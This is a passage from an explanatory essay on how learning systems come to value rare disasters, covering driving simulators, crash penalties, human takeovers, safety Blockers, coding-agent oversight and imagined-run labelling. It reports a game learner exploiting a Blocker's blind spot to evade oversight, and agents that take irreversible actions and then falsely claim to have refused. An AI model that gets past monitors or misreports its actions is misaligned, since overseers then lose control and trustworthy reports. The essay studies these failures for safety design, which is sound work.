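| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

(The ranked segments and the full test set come from different periods, so the columns aren't subsets of one another.)

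On the hardest 1%, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better copying method. On the full test set it had no advantage, and it covered less of the route. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures, but a large reward made driving less safe.

### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Lu and colleagues' program receives the positions of other vehicles as input, but a program that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can draw what the cameras would see. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 3D Gaussian splatting for this, which turns a recording into a cloud of coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They reconstructed 4,305 risky scenes in dense traffic and kept 337 of them for testing.

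RAD's reward penalizes hitting moving objects, hitting fixed ones, and straying too far from the expert's position or heading. Copying alone gave a collision rate of 22.9%, and reinforcement learning alone gave 14.3%. The best mixture, four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of copying, gave 8.9%. When the researchers removed only the penalty for hitting moving objects, the rate rose to 23.8%, about the same as for copying alone. The extra caution in this experiment therefore depended on a penalty that the designers wrote.

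A successor to RAD replaces the drawn images with an overhead map of the scene, which the simulator shifts as the car moves. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *RAD-2* that the collision rate on 512 difficult clips fell from 53.3% to 23.4%. In reconstructed scenes the improvement over RAD was much smaller, from 28.1% to 25.0%. The researchers selected all these scenes for danger, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the cars would crash in ordinary traffic.

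Other researchers generate dangerous scenes instead of searching for them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training scenes aimed at a particular planner. The table gives collision rates for two planners on NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash-avoidance test.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
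| Dangerous, but aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Written by rule, covering two of the test's three categories | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Aimed at the planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Dangerous scenes don't always help, as the second row shows for DiffusionDrive. Yet the same scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on a different benchmark, where the planner only predicts a path and doesn't follow it. As with ChauffeurNet, results from a test without any driving were a poor guide to the planner's safety when it drives.

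Robotaxi developers generate even rarer events. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D worlds. The simulator produces camera and laser data, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo uses these worlds to train its cars on rare cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). NVIDIA also has a generative driving simulator, called OmniDreams.

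### From the simulator to the road

There is little public evidence that these gains carry over to roads. Bansal and colleagues put ChauffeurNet in a real car and report that it behaved as it had in simulation, but their evidence is a set of videos, not crash rates. RAD-2 reports that real vehicles felt safer and drove more smoothly, which is a weaker claim than fewer crashes. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but their crash record reflects the whole system, so it can't show how much simulation contributed.

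A car can detect a rare hazard and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas slowed down but drove into an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall documents, the cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a lane that might be impassable. This was a single incident, and generated floods may have played no part in training the software. But even a perfect simulation of a flood would not settle how to weigh the danger of driving on against the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

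### How the penalty changes the driving

Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, and measure the loss from a crash, L, in trips. At high speed, 1 trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. At low speed, 1 in 100,000 does, but the delay costs 0.05. The expected values are

- high speed: 1 − 0.0001L
- low speed: 0.95 − 0.00001L

The two speeds are equally good when 0.00009L = 0.05, so low speed is better once the crash penalty L exceeds the value of about 556 trips. If the penalty is too large, the car does best by not driving at all.

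| Cost of a crash, in trips | High speed | Low speed | Staying parked | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.949 | 0 | high speed |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 | low speed |
| 50,000 | −4 | 0.45 | 0 | low speed |
| 100,000 | −9 | −0.05 | 0 | staying parked |

The change from low speed to staying parked comes at 95,000.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend checking a reward function before training anything. The designer finds the crash risk at which the function rates two options equally, then compares it with a risk that people would accept. Knox and colleagues applied this check and two others to published driving rewards, and most or all of them failed each one.

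The choice of training scenes can change the effective penalty. If a builder selects scenes in which both crash probabilities are ten times higher, the penalty above which the program drives slowly falls from 556 to about 56. A penalty of 100 then produces slow driving, as a penalty of 1,000 would in ordinary traffic. A program that recognises dangerous scenes early enough can avoid this by slowing down only in those scenes. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with training on more dangerous scenes making a program drive more slowly. Their combined program made 95% of the human's progress after training on all segments, 88% after training on the hardest 10%, and 75% after training on the hardest 1%, although the last figure varied widely between runs.

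### Where the number comes from

Designers often try a penalty, watch the car drive and adjust it until the driving looks right. Knox and colleagues found this practice throughout the work they reviewed and warn that its side effects usually go unexamined.

If the "right" behavior is whatever people do, tuning L brings back the original uncertainty. If people choose the low speed, every L between 556 and 95,000 reproduces their choice, so the designer is doing inverse reinforcement learning by hand and has found only a range. Now suppose the car meets thick fog, which the recordings don't include. Waiting for the fog to lift carries a penalty of 0.1 and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, so waiting is worthwhile only if L is above 1,000. A car with L = 600 drives into the fog and a car with L = 50,000 waits, though both matched the human choice during tuning.

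The range can be wider still if other parts of the training keep the car close to human behaviour. For example, RAD-2's reward includes a progress target based on the expert's progress. A car trained that way may keep a human pace under many different crash penalties, so its pace is even weaker evidence of whether the penalty is right.

A designer could instead start from the injuries that crashes cause. Medical scales rank injuries from minor to unsurvivable, which helps because high-speed crashes tend to cause worse injuries. Suppose the average penalty is 700 trips for a high-speed crash and 100 for a low-speed one. The slow policy is then better, at 0.949 against 0.93 for the fast one. If the designer had used the average of the two penalties, 400, for every crash, the fast policy would have looked better.

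A ranking of injuries doesn't determine how many trips an injury is worth, so Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit of reward. If a trip is worth $20, the official US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, equals 710,000 trips. Charging that for every crash would keep the car parked. But only about 1 in 420 vehicles involved in US crashes in 2024 was in a fatal crash. If we count one death for each of those vehicles and ignore injuries, the average crash costs about 1,700 trips, which favours low speed. The result depends on the prices of a trip and a life, and on whether a pedestrian who gains nothing from the trip would accept either price.

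Regulation can take part of the decision away from the designer. A limit of one crash per 50,000 trips would rule out the high speed for any value of L. Waymo's interim remedy for the flood problem also relies on limits. According to the NHTSA recall report (2026), weather rules and map changes keep the cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. But a car already on such a road when the water rises still has to choose between bad options.

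### Errors near the crash

Simulators tend to be least accurate in the situations that matter most here. RAD ends a run at the moment of collision because the simulated sensor data usually become too noisy afterwards, so the program never encounters the consequences that make one crash worse than another. RAD also reports weaknesses in simulating pedestrians, poor light and views that the cameras never recorded. Waymo reports that reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. Its generated scenes still look realistic, but a skidding car or a frightened pedestrian in them may not move as a real one would.

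Simulated traffic that replays a recording causes a different error, because it doesn't brake when the program's car does something new. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a program trained only by reinforcement learning slows down in an intersection and the car behind runs into it. In 15 of the 40 failures they examined from their combined program, another road user hit the program's car because that car had departed from the recording. The same was true of 6 of the 40 failures from the program that learned by copying, with practice in the simulator.

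If an error like this is large enough, no penalty can correct it. If replayed traffic adds 1 crash in 10,000 trips to the slow policy, slow driving appears to crash 11 times in 100,000 trips, compared with 10 for fast driving. Raising the penalty L then makes fast driving look even better. Before adjusting the penalty, a builder should check which policy crashes more often and who hit whom.

Tuning the penalty can also hide the opposite error. If the simulator exaggerates the high-speed crash rate tenfold, low speed scores higher at any L above about 51. A designer might settle on L = 100 because the simulated car then drives at a sensible human pace. Retraining with the same penalty in a more accurate simulator produces a car that drives fast, because the threshold is now 556.

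## Learning from human interventions

No simulator reproduces every crash accurately, so developers also test self-driving cars on real roads with a driver ready to take the wheel. An *intervention* occurs when a human overrides or blocks a system's action while it is running. Interventions can supply information that demonstrations lack, because a half-trained system makes mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. When it heads into situations that demonstrators avoid, the person supervising it shows where it has to stop.

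### What a takeover reveals

Suppose a robot carries parcels along the cliff path, and a supervisor walks behind it with a remote control. Taking over costs her k = 1 minute. One day the robot starts to drift towards the edge. If p is the extra chance of a fall from waiting a moment longer, waiting has an expected loss of pL. So

- a takeover implies pL ≥ k, or L ≥ k/p
- watching without acting suggests pL ≤ k, or L ≤ k/p.

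These are the limits from precautions again, but the drift raises p as the supervisor watches, so one incident can give both.

| Distance from the edge | Chance of a fall if she waits | What she does | Limit on L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 metres | 1 in 100,000 | watches | at most 100,000 |
| 1 metre | 1 in 10,000 | watches | at most 10,000 |
| Half a metre | 1 in 1,000 | takes over | at least 1,000 |

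L is then between 1,000 and 10,000. The storm ledge is worthwhile as long as L is below 20,000, so a planner would use it.

The upper limit holds only if the supervisor was attentive, quick enough and correctly informed. Suppose she decided to take over at 1 metre but needed a second to react, during which the robot drifted another half metre. Her decision shows that L is at least 10,000. She last chose to wait at 2 metres, so L could be as high as 100,000. The one-second delay raises both limits by a factor of ten, and the ledge may no longer be worth taking. If she was looking at her phone until the robot was half a metre from the edge, there is no upper limit. If she thought the turf was dry when it was wet, she acted on the wrong p, which distorts both limits.

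The lower limit may be too high, because it assumes that if she waits and the robot doesn't fall, it will correct itself and save her the minute. If the robot has only a 1 in 10 chance of correcting itself, waiting saves her a tenth of a minute on average, and her takeover shows only that L is at least 100.

Many supervisors intervene by pressing a button, which is so easy that doing it reveals little about L. If pressing it takes one second and the probability p of a fall is 1 in 10, failing to press it would suggest that a fall is no worse than losing 10 seconds. That inference is wrong if the supervisor was distracted. Making intervention easier improves safety, but it also makes it more dangerous to treat inaction as a choice.

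### Blocking the action

A builder can use interventions without estimating L from them. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called *action pruning*. In one example, a robot moves on a grid with lava pits, and a person blocks the robot when it tries to step into the lava. The learning program then receives a large negative reward and the information that the robot has not moved. The robot learns to avoid the lava without ever touching it. The person controls only what goes into and out of the program, so the method works with any learning algorithm.

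Abel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for supervisors with rough knowledge. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of each action's value is always within β of the truth, and she blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one. She will never block the best action, and no action she allows will be more than 4β worse than it. With β = 5 minutes, she blocks whatever looks more than 10 minutes worse, and no single mistake costs more than 20. (Smaller mistakes can still add up.)

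This condition is hard to meet for disasters, because β must also cover her error about the fall. If she estimates L at 1,000 when it is really a million, β must be at least 999,000, which makes the guarantee useless. She would still stop the robot from walking off the edge, but she would let it onto the storm ledge.

The researchers tested pruning on Catcher, a simple ball-catching game, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A program did the blocking instead of a human supervisor. After 400,000 actions, a learner without blocking had almost caught up with one with blocking, but its total score over that period was about five times worse.

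### The Atari experiment

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people oversee a program as it learned to play an Atari video game. They wanted it to learn without causing a single catastrophe, which they defined as an outcome of any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances. Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so they chose certain outcomes in the game to count as catastrophes.

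The experiment had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, one of two researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. They blocked catastrophic actions, and the learner received a penalty for each one.
2. The team trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.
3. The Blocker replaced the human, and the learner played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

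| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on Level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners with oversight still played well in Pong and Space Invaders.

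Saunders and colleagues compared this with learners that received penalties but were not blocked after the human stage. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners with no oversight, but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything a learner could gain by causing a catastrophe, so its size wasn't the problem. The researchers traced the failure in Pong to forgetting. Once a network avoids a danger, it sees few new examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after the network had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. Attempts fell to zero only when the researchers stopped the training and made the network always choose its top-rated action. Such a learner can have the right L and still need a Blocker for as long as it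 keeps learning.

The Blocker learned which actions people would forbid, but not how bad the outcomes were. The researchers chose the size of the penalty.

### When the learner finds the Blocker's mistakes

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote. A learner can repeat part of Level 1, where it scores more easily than on Level 2, by dying at the right moment. An early version of the Blocker prevented most of these deaths until the learner had played about 16 million frames. The learner then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't intervene because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

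The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero. The Pong Blocker was much more robust, stopping even a learner that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. A Blocker may be right about 99.99% of the frames from early training, but a learner that gains from the Blocker's mistakes will keep returning to the remaining 0.01%. A builder should therefore test a Blocker against learners that have a reason to get past it, and bring the human back when the learner starts visiting new places.

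All three games also had disasters that a person could avert at the last moment. A slow robot can stop at the edge of a cliff, but it may be too late to save a fast car by the time the danger is obvious. The car's supervisor has to intervene earlier, while the situation still looks almost normal, and a Blocker would have to learn to make this much harder judgement.

### The price in hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

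C = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophic one) × (catastrophic examples needed).

In Pong, the human had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Catastrophes were this frequent because the untrained learner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned not to, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from such a learner would take about 110 days without a break, or almost a year of eight-hour days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has one. Watching them all would take a person at least a year.

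The safer a system is, the longer it takes to collect examples of danger. If a self-driving car needed rescuing once every 10,000 miles, 120 rescues would take 1.2 million miles, or 48,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. And 120 examples were enough for only one, very simple kind of danger.

Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps after practising in a simulator. They also suggest letting the supervisor rest while the learner is far from danger, but that works only if the program that calls her back never misses a new kind of danger.

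### Copying the correction

A takeover also shows the learner how to recover. The supervisor steers the robot away from the edge, and the learner can add her actions to its training data. Like DAgger, this method collects data in situations that the learner got itself into, but the human controls the robot during the recovery.

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, tested this combination with four people and a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. Each person gave 20 full demonstrations in one condition. In another, they gave 10 demonstrations, then supervised 10 flights and took over when necessary. The trained drones landed successfully in 76% of test flights after demonstrations alone and in 90% after the combination, which used 38% less human data. Averaged over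 shorter and longer training sessions, the reduction in data was 32%. Learning from interventions alone worked worst, because the drone started with random behaviour. Four participants are too few to measure the gain precisely, but starting with demonstrations makes sense because they teach the basic skill, and interventions can then correct the mistakes that remain.

Like recovery examples, copied corrections don't show how bad a crash would be. Human corrections are also often imperfect. *SiLRI*, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), sets how closely a robot must follow its operator in each state based on how uncertain the operator's corrections are there. This is sensible for ordinary skills, but I would be careful with it near a disaster. People who swerve to avoid a pedestrian may go left or right, and that inconsistency doesn't mean avoiding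 the pedestrian is unimportant.

### Penalties and bonuses

A learner can also treat a takeover as a penalty for whatever it did just before, as in RLIF, a method mentioned in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). The builder still has to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose it is 100 minutes, and the supervisor usually steps in when the chance of a fall is 1 in 1,000. The penalty equals the expected loss only if L = 100,000 minutes. The supervisor's takeovers show where the danger is, but that figure for L comes from the builder's choice of penalty.

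If a robot makes 20 decisions a second and its supervisor reacts a second late, the penalty falls on a decision about 20 steps after the mistake. *GAINS* (2026) reports that intervention signals are often delayed and inconsistent when robots make decisions this quickly. Its method estimates a range of possible total rewards for each action instead of one average, and explores pessimistically.

Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus to the human's corrective actions instead of penalising the mistake. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus also raises the value of the states that lead to it, so a learner could come to prefer getting into trouble because a human takeover brings the bonus. Their method prevents this by using two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the choice of actions. The other includes only the task reward and supplies the value of whatever comes next,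 so the bonus can't spread back to the mistake.

In simulation and on real robots, the method's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods. At a cliff edge, though, relying on a bonus alone would be risky, because the learner still has no basis for penalizing the edge itself.

### Why people really step in

To infer L from takeovers, a learner needs to know what triggers them. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, and found that they tended to step in when the task had stalled or was going backwards. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people took over at that moment. Many models instead assume that people react to a single bad action.

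The researchers turned this into a simple model in which a supervisor intervenes with one probability when recent progress is below some level and with another when it isn't. To test it, they ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with simulated supervisors. The ranking exactly matched the one from real people, while models based on single bad actions or random interventions matched it less well. Six is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat every takeover as a sign of danger.

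The time a takeover saves is a side benefit, like the avoided fine, and must be subtracted from k. Suppose a robot is stuck beside the cliff and would waste 3 minutes getting free. Someone who moves it in 1 minute saves time even if a fall would be harmless, so the system can't infer anything about L from the takeover. The same problem arises when a passenger takes the wheel because the car brakes too sharply for comfort.

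*OHP-RL* (2026) allows for mixed motives by treating interventions as preferences about both safety and the task. It learns how much weight to give them in each state. But the weight alone doesn't show whether a supervisor stepped in because she feared a fall or because she was impatient.

Automating takeovers can extend the confusion between poor progress and danger. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a program to detect unproductive exploration and return the robot to a promising state. On real robots, this raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods. But a robot moving quickly towards a cliff edge may look productive, so the program could fail to intervene before it falls. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) is more relevant to disasters, because its operators can take over a robot hand before it fails in a way it can't recover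 from.

### How often people interrupt software agents

Coding agents, which write and run software on a person's behalf, provide much larger records of human oversight. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after another 45.7%, according to a language model's classification of the objections. Objections after the fact were about ten times as common as interruptions. A developer can still correct a badly named variable at that point, but an objection comes too late to prevent the agent from deleting a database.

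People objected about as often when the agent had written almost all of the final code as when it had written none of it. Yet the mostly agent-written code introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people, so the frequency of objections was a poor guide to this danger. A likely reason is that developers mainly step in when an agent departs from what they asked for, as the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found. Most do care about serious damage, since 65% want the agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code.

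People may approve an agent's request without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of these requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran a controlled test. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

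Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, the drop during a session suggests that people get used to clicking "yes".

The inequality gives ridiculous results if a learner takes these approvals at face value. If refusing the command would cause a 5-second delay and running it has an even chance of destroying important data, approval implies that losing the data is no worse than a 10-second delay.

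### Counting silence correctly

A builder can plant harmless tests, like the one in Anthropic's study, to estimate the fraction h of dangerous actions that a supervisor notices. N actions without an intervention then provide about as much evidence as hN actions under perfect attention. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 approvals from a perfectly attentive person would put the rate of dangerous commands below about 0.3%. If h is 13.6%, the same 1,000 approvals would only put it below about 2.2%.

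The measurement needs repeating because users' trust changes. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks. They may have been choosing better moments to check, so less approval doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight.

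Suppose a robot's supervisor notices 90% of dangers in her first week and 30% in her tenth. She will take over two-thirds less often even if the robot hasn't improved. A learner that treats every hour without a takeover as proof of safety will take more risks as she notices fewer dangers.

The record of each takeover should therefore include more than its time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people intervene, how much of the work they do, when they step in and whether they hand control back. None of these measures gives the reason for a takeover, so a builder could also let the supervisor mark each one as danger, delay or preference. Only takeovers marked as danger belong in an estimate of L. Marking has to be quick and optional until the danger has passed, or it will give her another reason to hesitate.

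## Asking people about outcomes nobody has shown

A supervisor can take over only in dangers the robot gets into, but people also have opinions about dangers that never arise. Someone who has never fallen off a cliff can still say that a fatal fall is worse than a broken leg. Asking people may therefore make up for how little careful behaviour reveals about disasters. Builders can ask before the system runs or while it runs, and people have already answered some of the questions in writing.

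### Rating imagined runs

To ask people about a disaster, a builder needs something to show them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that generates imagined runs for a person to label.

1. Record some behaviour and train a model of the physics on it.
2. Use the model to imagine informative runs, and have the person label each step good, neutral or unsafe.
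3. Train several neural networks to predict the labels. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Deploy an agent that plans with the physics model and the predicted labels.

In step 2, the method searches for the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how likely the run is under the physics model and J(τ) is how useful its labels would be. A large λ keeps the runs realistic, and a small one allows stranger runs. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which favour

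- runs whose labels the networks disagree about
- runs that the networks rate highly, perhaps wrongly
- runs that the networks rate as dangerous
- runs unlike any that the person has labelled.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map that also contained a trap. It trained from a corner far from the trap but started the test in the corner near it. Two simpler methods collected labels only for places the agent reached during training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it in 75% of test runs. ReQueST collected labels for imagined positions inside the trap, so it learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

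The highly rated runs also exposed a mistake. In the networks' training data, rewards appeared as the agent moved up and to the right, so the networks predicted that going past the goal in the same direction would be good too. The user labelled those positions neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

The users in these tests were programs that knew the true reward, so the results don't reflect human error. In the map test, ReQueST could also query users about any position, even one the agent was unlikely to reach in training. In a car-racing game, by contrast, unrealistic runs were hard to interpret, and realistic ones worked best. Leaving out the runs rated as dangerous did the most harm in that game, because the data otherwise contained few unsafe situations. When the agent started the map test from its training corner, ReQueST had no advantage over labelling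 real runs. Imagined runs are therefore most useful for places the system might reach later but doesn't reach in training.

### What "unsafe" is worth

ReQueST turns the labels into a reward by multiplying each label's probability by a fixed value, chosen by the designers, and adding up the results. If the networks give a step a 20% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being neutral, its reward on the map is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

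| Task | Good | Neutral | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map with a trap | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Car racing | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An unsafe step cancels ten good steps on the map, but only a tenth of a good step in the racing game, because the researchers didn't want the car to be too cautious. Relative to a good step, an unsafe step is therefore a hundred times worse on the map than in the game. The user's labels show where the danger is, but the designer still sets L.

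A builder can ask people for more than labels. Reddy and colleagues mention that people could compare runs instead. Asking the walker one question would show whether to cross the vegetable garden or the mine shaft in a flood, which the list of forbidden squares couldn't show. To settle the storm ledge without sending anyone near it, the builder could ask whether the walker would accept a 2-minute delay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall. For someone with an ordinary attitude to risk, "yes" means that L is at least 20,000.

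### Ratings from real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional game. The agent sees the game in first person and must collect three apples. In one version it can fall off the edge of the arena. In another it must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determines the reward that an ordinary learner receives, so moving them corrupts that reward.

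Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game and trying to stay safe. Their 15,000 recordings trained a network to predict what the agent would see after each action. One contractor then spent 10 hours rating 700 clips generated by the network, drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

| Learner, in the version with an edge | Apples collected, out of 3 | Falls |
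| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 1 | in about half of test runs |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | more than 900 in training, at best |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in total than ordinary learning |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and collected new ratings, the final agent was about as safe as before. The contractors gave the lowest rating both to falling and to getting too close to the edge, so the learner could probably learn to avoid the edge without a realistic picture of a fall.

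This depends on there being situations close to danger that people can see. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which can go from safe to ruined almost instantly. Practising with plastic cups might help. People also have to recognise the danger, which may be impossible if a future system finds ways to tamper with its reward that no human would notice.

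The blocks version was harder. Ordinary learners barely collected any apples. They pushed the blocks apart instead, which kept their reward permanently high. Only ReQueST could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

The designers again had to choose L themselves, because the ratings did not determine it. The contractors' instructions described danger as "all or nothing" and gave everything unsafe the same lowest rating. The designers turned that rating into a reward of −1 per step and added a bonus of 100 for eating an apple. The agent planned 100 steps ahead and discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so a plan spent entirely at the lowest rating would lose about 63. A plan that ate an apple after 20 steps and then went over the edge would still score about 37, compared with 0 for doing nothing. This is harmless when the agent can get an apple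 safely, but if the only apple lay beside the edge, the agent could choose to eat it even if it then fell.

The instructions also told contractors to give a neutral rating to clips too blurry to understand. Predictions can become blurry when the model has too little data, so this rule may give unfamiliar places a neutral value, while a pessimistic learner would give them a low one. A builder worried about disasters should at least record "can't tell" separately from "harmless".

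Checking the result before deployment remains difficult. The researchers chose settings for the reward network by running the agent in the actual game, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. Their learned simulator wasn't accurate enough to replace that test.

### Disasters in writing

Recordings of careful walkers contain no falls, but inquests, news stories and memoirs describe falls and their consequences at length. Language models, programs that learn to continue text, train on these descriptions as well as on accounts of ordinary behaviour. They can therefore learn that a fatal fall is far worse than a sprained ankle without a demonstration of either.

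Written accounts are more useful for ranking harms than for measuring how bad each one is. If a report calls a death a tragedy, we still can't tell whether L is above or below 20,000 minutes. Written accounts are also unreliable for estimating frequencies, because people write about fatal falls more often than uneventful walks. But they include what people say about the value of an outcome, which is the kind of evidence recordings lack most.

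An agent built on a language model writes its next action as text, such as a command to delete a folder, and other software carries it out. Written knowledge of disasters may not be enough to stop such an agent from taking an action it knows to be harmful. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, found a pattern it calls "post-hoc abstention", in which the agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. The claim suggests that the agent can identify the problem, but it comes too late to prevent the harm and could mislead a supervisor who reads only the final message.

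Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder to free up space. It can say how bad it would be to lose the only copy of someone's work, but it also has to find out whether this folder is the only copy. *AgentAbstain* points out that agents may need several steps of investigation before they can tell whether to proceed. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the folder is the only copy, and replacing the work would take 5,000 minutes, deleting the folder without checking loses 50 minutes on average, so a one-minute check is clearly worthwhile. An agent could give every figure in this calculation when asked and still delete the folder, because nothing in the system makes it do the calculation before acting.

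Agents also need a way to stop. The standard prompt in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) has the agent output its next action or a final answer, with no mention of quitting. The study concludes that agents are safer when they quit selectively. Builders have to test for quitting too often as well, because an agent that always quits would do perfectly on a test that only counts disasters. *AgentAbstain* therefore uses a paired design to measure whether agents are well calibrated about when to act.

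Separate software can check a command before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. If 5% of commands are invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 48 correct warnings and 95 false ones, and people who see that many false warnings may start to ignore the correct ones too. The checker also tests only whether a command is valid, so it could approve one that deletes the only copy of a folder.

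### Asking during the run

A learner that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a *mentor* to show what they would do in the current situation.

The learner tries to maximise its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. This is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened yet. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 37%. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the learner's own.

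Learning theory usually requires only the average regret per step to shrink towards zero, which a learner can achieve even if it makes many serious mistakes in a long run. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

The learner sees only the mentor's answers, never the chances of avoiding catastrophe. The calculation assumes *local generalization* and doesn't use L. Under this assumption, if the learner copies what the mentor would do in a situation a distance d away instead of in the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most K × d, for some constant K.

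Even with this assumption, the answer is no in general. One counterexample is a path of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, either the left or the right side is safe, with no pattern from one section to the next. The wrong side is harmless at the ends of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With K = 1, the danger of being on the wrong side averages 1 in 40,000 per step.

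Suppose the learner takes a million steps at random places on this path and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections still have no answer, so it guesses there and picks the wrong side about 450,000 times. Its chance of getting through is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as runs get longer.

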